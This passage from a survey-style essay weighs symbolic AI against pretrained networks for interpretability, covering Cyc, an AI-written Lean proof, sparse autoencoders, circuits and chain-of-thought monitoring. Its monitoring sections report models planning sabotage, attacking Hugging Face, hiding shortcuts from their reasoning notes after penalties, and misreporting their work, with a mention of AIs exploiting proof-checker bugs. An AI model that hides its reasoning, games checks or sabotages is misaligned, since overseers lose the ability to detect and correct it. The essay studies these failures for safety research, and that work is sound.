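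These explanations were faithful, but William Clancey, who tried to teach medical students with the rules, reported in 1983 that they left out the reasons behind the rules. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule didn't mention teeth, so a student could not tell when an infection was dangerous enough to justify an exception. Another rule, about alcoholism, checked that the patient was over 17 to keep the program from asking whether a small child drank alcohol. An AI given rules without reasons would have the same problem as the students in any case its designers had not foreseen.

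Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation found their XCON program increasingly difficult to modify as it gained rules, though it still performed well. The company used it from 1980 to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together. It started with fewer than 1,000 rules. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that it had 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year. When several rules fitted a situation, XCON generally preferred the most specific one, so a new rule could stop an old one from applying without anyone noticing. The company eventually developed a new rule language, RIME, to give the rules more structure.

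Cyc is the most extensive attempt to build AI from hand-written knowledge. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project estimates that it took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Cyc's founder Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argue that even a long argument from Cyc can be trustworthy, because its full line of reasoning is always available and people can trace where each piece of knowledge came from. They also say that Cyc can reason in real time in a very expressive logic, whereas most symbolic systems use a less expressive one to stay fast. They expect a trustworthy general AI to combine Cyc's approach with that of language models, and do not propose Cyc as a replacement.

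Being able to trace Cyc's reasoning is a real advantage. If Cyc reaches a false conclusion by valid steps, an auditor can look for the false statement it started from. No comparable record exists for a language model's answer. But a trace explains only a conclusion that Cyc has already reached. People generally have to run Cyc to learn what it would conclude in a new case, as they do with a neural network.

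Outsiders have also had little chance to test the claim, since explicit knowledge helps people inspect a system only if they have access to it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) shares Lenat and Marcus's distrust of language models, yet describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, with a lukewarm reception outside the company that owns it. The paper suggests that Cyc may have had little influence on AI research because it is a closed system.

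### A proof of 17 million lines

A more recent example is Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The version Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 contains 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every step is explicit, but at ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained any comments, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

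Checking the proof was much faster. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the files compile and that the proof is valid and proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Experts had already vetted that statement. One independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

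People therefore had to understand only the claim, which takes up two files. Understanding the rest has been much harder. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, uses an automatic classifier to guess each file's branch of mathematics. Its guesses match a language model's reading only about half the time. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, whose web page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) collects checks of the proof, used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. The November 22 draft was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen statements it did not prove.

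Much of the proof's length was unnecessary. Alpöge later said he had made it long partly because he found big numbers funny (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). But volunteers who tried to shorten it by deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and Jay says their shorter version never compiled.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, or five weeks of reading at the same speed, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it the next day. They also released an edition meant for people, with about 300,000 lines of code and extensive documentation. The most readable version is about four times as long as the shortest, so length alone is a poor guide to how well people can follow a text. The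 rewrite is encouraging for explicit systems because people could make the proof far more readable and then check by computer that it still proved the same thing.

Many mathematicians want more than a correct answer. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs should give people ideas they can grasp and share, and that a machine can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it. But people can come to understand a proof later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof of a related result that human experts had already made sense of.

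Checking the proof of a theorem may be enough, because if every step is valid, the conclusion is true, however strange the middle of the proof looks. But any rule in an AI's knowledge base might change what the system does, and a computer can check the system only for properties that someone has managed to state.

Machine checking also requires trust in the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, warns that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before a successful check means much. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI attempt this unprompted, but he wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean community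 used it on the Riemann proof.

### Is there a more readable route to capable AI?

Critics of deep learning often call neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning huge tables of numbers that nobody can read. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay, replies that equally capable AI built any other way would probably be no easier to read.

The essay argues that general intelligence may require a very large number of simple connected units. As evidence, it notes that evolution made animals smarter by giving them more neurons, and that neural networks took only a few years to overtake the vision, speech and translation programs that engineers had spent decades building by hand. It acknowledges that this isn't proof. It also argues that today's networks are about the easiest systems of connected units to study, because their calculations happen in a fixed order and researchers can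 copy every number in them. In a system that worked more like a brain, signals would arrive at irregular times, and some connections would perhaps be very hard to measure.

Its most important argument for premise 3 is that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. Human text covers everything people talk about, so any system that predicts it as well as GPT-4 does needs an enormous amount of knowledge about the world. The essay predicts that such a system would be hard to read at first, whatever its design.

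The history of symbolic AI fits this prediction. XCON became hard to maintain even though it covered only computer orders, and Cyc is already far too large for a person to read. But the Riemann proof suggests that organisation matters too. The edition for human readers proves the same theorems as the first version but is much easier to follow. The amount of knowledge a system needs may limit how short its description can be, but descriptions of that length may not all be equally hard to use. Nobody has built a symbolic system with GPT-4's range, so the prediction remains untested.

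There is also some tension in the essay's optimism about reading neural networks. If researchers could translate a network into concepts and rules that people understand, the translation would be a readable system with much of the same knowledge. It would then be reasonable to wish that someone had built such a system directly. It could still be easier to train the network and then translate it, much as Claude helped produce the long proof before the short one.

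People may not need to read all of a system. An AI's knowledge of chemistry could remain obscure if its aims were explicit and people could be confident that it acted on them. LeCun's design with built-in objectives has a similar structure. But aims refer to things in the world, so a readable aim can still go wrong if the concepts in it are mislabelled.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in 2019. She argued that when the stakes are high, people should use models that are readable from the start instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. A separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of convictions, many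 models often do about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple.

Rudin's example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She and her colleagues found a list of three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can read these rules and object, for instance, that one treats young men more harshly than young women.

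Readable models have also helped people catch dangerous mistakes. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. In the data, asthma patients survived more often, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Rich Caruana and colleagues recount that a rule-learning program trained on these data had produced the pattern as a written rule, which doctors could recognise as unsafe to act on. The researchers then rejected their neural networks, although they were more accurate, because they might contain similar mistakes that nobody could see.

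Rudin and the essay can both be right, since their claims mostly concern different tasks. Her strongest evidence comes from tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. She and others have also made image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but each does one narrow job. Her evidence favours a readable model for deciding whether a hospital should admit a pneumonia patient, or for a safety check with a few well-defined inputs. It gives little reason to expect an equally readable system that could discuss the diagnosis with the patient, look up new research and write to the insurance company.

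## How readable pretrained networks are

The systems that can hold such a conversation today are pretrained networks, and people can read them in two ways. They can study the calculations inside the network, which is called mechanistic interpretability, or they can read the notes that many models write in ordinary language while working on a problem. A design that learned from less human text might have calculations that are easier to follow, but it might not be able to write such notes.

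### Finding features

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each number comes from one neuron, but a neuron rarely has a single meaning, because the network represents different concepts with overlapping sets of neurons.

Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that rewrites a list of activations **x** as a much longer list of features **f**, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from that list. In the basic version, training minimises

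|**x** − **x̂**|² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ,

where **x̂** is the rebuilt list and no feature can be negative. The squared difference penalises mistakes in rebuilding, the sum penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name.

In 2024, Anthropic used this method to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned it up far beyond its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. But they found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though the model could list all of them.

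*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several other problems. Some features never activate, and some duplicate others. A general feature may fail to activate where a more specific one applies, so a feature for words beginning with S might miss "snake". Training two autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points can also produce different features, which makes it hard to argue that either set is the network's own.

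### Tracing circuits and testing them

A list of features shows what a network represents but not how it gets from a question to an answer. To find out how, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that together perform a task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as experimental work in which researchers propose what some internal parts do, predict what will happen if those parts change, and then change them.

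In an example from 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had apparently worked out the state first and then its capital, rather than simply memorising that Dallas goes with Austin.

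Two ratios show how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines them for a model that has to predict the word "eat":

faithfulness = P(eat | only the circuit works) / P(eat | everything works)

completeness = P(eat | everything but the circuit works) / P(eat | everything works).

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness. The paper's circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95 and 0.2. The circuit was almost enough by itself, but without it the rest of the network could still produce a fifth of the original probability.

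Reliable tests of how a network produces its answers are slow. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one prompt into the network while it processes another, and check whether the answer changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as strong causal evidence that is slow to collect, while faster methods only estimate the effect. It also reports that most detailed circuit studies have covered small models, narrow tasks or synthetic tests.

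AI agents can do some of the work of interpreting networks. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 semi-synthetic circuits, using 163 notes on what the components do to check the agents' answers. The agents observed each component, guessed its role and tested the guess. They produced useful explanations, but Khan and colleagues consider reliable validation the main remaining obstacle, and ordinary networks don't come with notes to check the answers against.

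### Networks trained to be easier to read

Developers can train a network to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling an ordinary one afterwards. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with small language models trained to predict Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

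The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network locates the detected mark and copies its type. This circuit alone does the task almost perfectly, and people can follow every step.

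Understanding a second circuit let the team predict a failure. The network has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The team reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete network did make this mistake, which supports the team's explanation much more strongly than plausibility alone would. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

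*Weight-sparse transformers* also reports that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is already difficult. Each circuit the team interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and the bracket circuit was harder to isolate because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

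This achieves premise 3 by sacrificing premise 4, and it uses no written-in knowledge. There may be more efficient ways to benefit from sparse training. In an early test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned a translation between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, which made it more likely to produce the other mark. They suggest training such a sparse model only for a narrow but important subject, such as deception.

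Later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

### How much the explanations leave out

As of November 2026, explanations of a network's internals are often incomplete and scale poorly, according to Barez and colleagues, and most circuit methods explain a single output token. An AI agent can write many thousands of tokens in one task. When Anthropic published the Dallas example, its researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

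An explanation also covers only the behaviour that researchers chose to study. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that knowing why a model copies a name in one kind of sentence doesn't explain why it refuses an unsafe request. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if their method works well. They also think capable models might do some things in ways that have no simple description.

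Because an autoencoder can miss features, it is better at finding a particular alignment problem than at ruling one out. If a feature for deception is inactive, the model may be honest, or it may represent this kind of deception with features the autoencoder missed, as it missed those for 40% of London's boroughs.

### Reasoning in ordinary language

A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A later layer's result can get back to an earlier layer only through a token that the model writes and then reads. For a long enough calculation, a model therefore has to write down intermediate results, which are called its chain of thought.

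Nothing in this design forces the notes to be readable, and a model could in principle use words as a private code. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) attribute the notes' readability to pretraining, in which models learn to use language much as people do. If they are right, reading the notes, one of the best ways to inspect current AI, works because developers trained it on human text. This is among the strongest reasons to doubt that a system that learns from less human text would be easier to inspect.

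A model's notes can reveal misbehaviour, and models have written "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons why this can happen. First, some tasks are too hard to do without notes, and the most serious harms, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, probably need long planning. Second, models tend to write down reasoning that they could have done silently, though this habit is easier to lose than the need for notes on hard tasks. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer, so training puts little direct pressure on the model to make its notes look innocent.

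Chains of thought have already proved useful outside the laboratory. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

Korbak and colleagues also expect that developers could lose this source of evidence. With enough reinforcement learning, the notes might drift away from normal English, because training rewards only the final answer. Developers might change the notes deliberately by rewarding or penalising them, or accidentally, since the same weights produce both the notes and the answers that raters judge. They might also adopt a design that can reason at length without writing its reasoning down. The paper asks developers to measure how well they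 can monitor their models, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Even now, innocent-looking notes are only weak evidence that a model is behaving well. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers put hints in questions and checked whether reasoning models acknowledged using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, describes models that misreport their own work after a note as bland as "Let me summarize what I've done." In such cases, the model may have no plan to deceive that a monitor could find.

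Researchers have begun to measure the problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores notes for legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow them, and for coverage, meaning whether they contain the reasoning behind the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, tests a monitor directly and calculates

score = (share of misbehaviour it flags) × (share of good behaviour it lets pass).

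A monitor that gets each right 90% of the time scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores 0. The study found that monitors do better when they read the notes than when they see only a model's actions. It also found that monitors could generally, though not perfectly, monitor leading models, and that longer notes usually made this easier.

### A penalty that reached the notes

Google ran into one of these dangers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any released model.

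*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's full safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the notes, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the notes, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

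If the 26% rise is a fair measure of actual shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention in its notes would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who searched the notes for talk of cheating would have found slightly less of it, even though cheating had increased.

OpenAI's researchers had seen the same pattern in 2025, when they deliberately penalised a model for writing about cheating and it learned to cheat without writing about it. Google cites its own accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

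Some training on the notes may still be safe. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its notes help a reader predict its output. The method uses no monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool. It made the notes easier to monitor in three test models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less revealing. It is less clear how well the method would work on a capable model that had something to hide.

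### Reasoning without writing

Many safety researchers became alarmed in September 2026 when news outlets reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth passes information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each token, so it can do more computation per token. This makes the model cheaper to run but leaves less written reasoning for people to read.

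Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that, at that depth, Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning. According to Kahn, several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's own tests give some support to this concern. According to the company's report, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's notes contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

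More training on text prediction may have a similar effect even without a new design. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that base models that predict text better can also solve more problems without notes. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this link. Better pretraining is therefore making models less dependent on the notes that pretraining on human text made readable. Pachocki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its notes contain. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their notes.

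The evidence on control is mixed. Earlier work by OpenAI found that larger models had more control over their notes, but that longer reasoning and additional post-training reduced it. The company judged at the time that this was unlikely to be a major risk yet. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more such control than any current model, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test didn't exist.

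### Are smaller models easier to read?

Networks trained on less data are usually smaller, and some evidence suggests that small networks are easier to interpret. In their 2023 TinyStories paper, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained very small language models on simple children's stories. One neuron they examined responded when a story introduced its main character, whereas one they examined in the much larger GPT-2 XL had no obvious role. They called this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the size of the network or the simplicity of the stories made the difference.

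For a fair comparison, the smaller network would have to know as much as the larger one. It might then be harder to read, because it would have to fit the same concepts into fewer dimensions. By the formula that Li, Chen and colleagues used for entanglement, a network with 1,000 concepts in 100 dimensions has at least one concept with an entanglement score of 0.095 or more. In 50 dimensions, at least one concept scores 0.138 or more.

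Gao and colleagues found something similar in practice. When they made a network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret. For example, spreading a million connections over 100,000 neurons instead of 10,000 leaves each neuron with an average of 10 connections instead of 100. So a readable network may need to be large, with few connections per neuron.

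Small models may have a clearer advantage when it comes to monitoring their written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that developers can often replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which has similar ability and is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run. The smaller models in that study had still learned from human text, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of the amount of training data.

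The alternatives to scaled pretraining differ a good deal in what they would leave for people to read.

| Design | Calculations inside the network | Written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on carefully chosen text | Current tools apply | Probably still readable |
| Small pretrained model that reasons for longer | Perhaps easier to trace, if it also knows less | Probably easier to monitor |
| Network that reasons mainly in hidden states | More reasoning to trace | Few or none |
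| Learning from reward without human text | Concepts may be unfamiliar to people | None in ordinary language by default |
| Neurosymbolic system | Current tools apply to the neural part | A record of the symbolic steps instead |

A neurosymbolic system would be easiest to read if it did most of its reasoning with symbols whose meanings matched their names. Marra and colleagues suggest tracing circuits in the neural part to find out how it produced its symbols, so people would still face the difficulties of reading a network there. A small network that repeatedly updates a hidden state has fewer weights to examine, but people would have to find its reasoning in the activations.

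AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, but researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere found that its network represented many ideas that chess players already use, such as the safety of the king. Later research extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved more of the positions that depended on them. This is encouraging because it shows that people can learn concepts from a system that never learned from them. But chess players had centuries of vocabulary to compare with the network's activity, and they could test a new idea on a board. Checking what an unfamiliar concept meant would be much harder in a system that managed a hospital or negotiated contracts.

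## Built-in knowledge against scale

AlphaZero could find chess ideas that were new to grandmasters because its designers gave it the rules of the game and nothing about how to play well. Earlier chess programs contained expert knowledge that people had refined for decades, and AlphaZero overtook the strongest of them within hours. Premise 4 is that developers can make a structured system capable enough to matter without losing its advantages, and results like this are the main reason to doubt it.

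### What Sutton claimed

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who put more computation into search and learning.

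He thinks the underlying reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount. He accepts that researchers can use both built-in knowledge and computation. But in practice, time spent on one takes time from the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

The claim can be made more precise. On many tasks, a network's error falls with the computation *C* used to train it roughly as

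error = *F* × *C*^(−γ),

where *F* is the error at one unit of computation and γ is how quickly more computation helps. Suppose built-in knowledge gives a structured system a lower *F* than a general one. The general system catches up only if it has the larger γ, and it does so at

*C* = (*F*_general / *F*_structured)^(1/(γ_general − γ_structured)).

If a general method starts with twice the error of a method with built-in knowledge, and its scaling exponent γ is higher by 0.1, it needs about a thousand times the starting computation to catch up. If the two exponents are equal, it never catches up. Sutton's essay includes no measurements of this kind, so his examples show that general methods have often overtaken those with built-in knowledge, but they don't show that this has to happen.

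Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton's essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. The "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have lost to those relying on computation. The hard reading goes beyond what Sutton wrote, since someone had to invent the search and learning methods he praises, but the soft reading is enough to threaten premise 4.

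### Whose knowledge counts

Language models don't fit the soft reading neatly, because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from text that people wrote. In September 2025, Sutton told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson, in which methods built on human knowledge are overtaken. Patel suggested that such learners could start from a language model. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but that it has always turned out badly.

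Rogers, who works at the IT University of Copenhagen, thinks Sutton's essay has a loophole, because he warned researchers against building in their own knowledge but didn't mention knowledge that arrives in the training data. A chess or Go program can generate an unlimited number of equally informative games. Text has to come from people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Machine-written text can teach a model what a summary looks like, but not new facts to put in one. Rogers also notes that developers now choose training text to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to when developers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, except that they now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. In her view, a system that models human knowledge will always depend on people to supply it.

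This disagreement matters for both sides of the alignment debate. If Sutton is right, human text may be abandoned, as handwritten chess knowledge was, and the most capable systems will learn mainly from reward, which Byrnes considers the most dangerous case. Those who think pretraining on human text makes AI easier to align would then lose their advantage too. If Rogers is right, AI should depend on people longest in subjects like ethics, where no simulator can score an answer. Trask objects to Sutton's forecast in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, arguing that relearning everything from scratch would probably take an enormous amount of computation, which imitation saves.

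### Go, one piece of knowledge at a time

DeepMind's Go programs are an unusually clear test because DeepMind documented what human knowledge each version used. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 first learned to predict expert moves, then improved through self-play, and it relied partly on human-designed features. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random weights and learned only by playing itself.

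Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then follows 1,600 promising continuations and selects a move that is usually better than the one the network rated highest. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices more closely and predict the winner more accurately. This improves the next search, which then produces better moves to train on.

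After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same learning algorithm and kind of network but also learned from human games and used handcrafted features. In the ratings below, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

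| Program | Human games and handcrafted features | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

The team also trained an identical network on expert games alone. It played better than the self-taught network at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours. Human knowledge helped at first and then limited the network's play, as Sutton describes.

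The table gives much less support to the idea that scale is enough. The largest gain, 1,119 points, came between Lee and Master, which both used human knowledge. Removing that knowledge added 327 points. In a separate comparison, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that David Silver, who led the work, said "algorithms matter much more" than people assume when they credit data and computation.

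As the last row shows, AlphaGo Zero's network was weaker than the 2015 program when it played without search. The search uses exact rules that the designers wrote in to simulate each continuation and score finished games. The program also used the fact that a Go position means the same when rotated or reflected.

AlphaZero gave up even those symmetries, since chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Against Stockfish, a leading chess program full of human expertise, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be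 both general and strong. Stockfish later adopted a neural network and kept its explicit tree of moves.

DeepMind discarded human opinions about good play but kept the exact rules of Go. This supports structured design more than the usual retelling suggests, because the rules specify what counts as winning, and a specification is what safety researchers most want to write down. But an AI assistant has no equivalent of those rules, and people's guidance about good conduct is much more like the opinions DeepMind discarded.

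### From special provers to general models

A different kind of overtaking occurred at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof. The original AlphaGeometry had trained its network on artificial problems produced in a symbolic language. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and wrote its proofs in Lean. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's latest AI models might bring us one step closer*, the pair scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won.

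Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general model, worked from the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's four and a half hours. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it scored 35 points and reached the gold-medal standard. Human knowledge still went into the system, which is the loophole Rogers describes. TechBriefly's *Google's AI just aced a math olympiad* (2025) mentions a selected collection of good solutions and general tips for approaching olympiad problems.

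The comparison is loose because the problems differed and Gemini had the benefit of another year of general progress. AlphaProof was also built on a language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate built-in structure from pretraining. The change to Gemini gave up Lean's guarantee that the proofs were valid, so people had to grade them.

In 2026 general models regained the guarantee of formal proof by writing Lean themselves, as Claude did when it and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. They no longer depend on experts to translate for them. Specialised provers lost their lead, but the formal language they used became more valuable, because a checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks. This is probably the most encouraging result for premise 4. Built-in structure tends to fall behind when it competes with a learned system at finding answers, but it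 can keep up when it only has to check them, as long as someone can state exactly what a correct answer is.

### Where built-in structure keeps its lead

If someone rotates a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples. An equivariant network has it built in, so that

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

for every rotation *g*, where *x* is the molecule and *f*(*x*) the predicted forces. Sutton named symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. Yet he also noted that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image, and "certain kinds of invariances".

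Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained ordinary transformers and equivariant ones, which have symmetry built in, to predict how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant model outperformed the ordinary one by a similar factor across a thousandfold range of training computation. It also needed less data, though the ordinary model could close that gap in data efficiency by training for long enough on randomly rotated and reflected copies of the same examples.

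In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, a study of molecules, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and fitted the earlier formula relating error to computation. The last column below is calculated from their exponents.

| Built-in rotational symmetry | γ | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
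|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | About 130 times |
| Simple vectors | 0.173 | About 55 times |
| Distances and angles | 0.255 | About 15 times |
| Higher-order geometric quantities | 0.403 | About 6 times |

On the fitted curves, the more structured network, in the bottom row, does worse than the one above it when computation is very scarce but overtakes it as training grows. This reverses the pattern described in the bitter lesson, where built-in structure helps at first but loses at scale.

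How knowledge is built into a model affects how well the model scales. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left the network unconstrained and penalised it for breaking the symmetry, γ for computation did not improve. Another way of teaching symmetry may work better. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a generic transformer trained with an objective that shapes its internal representations. This transformer scaled better than one that relied on rotated examples.

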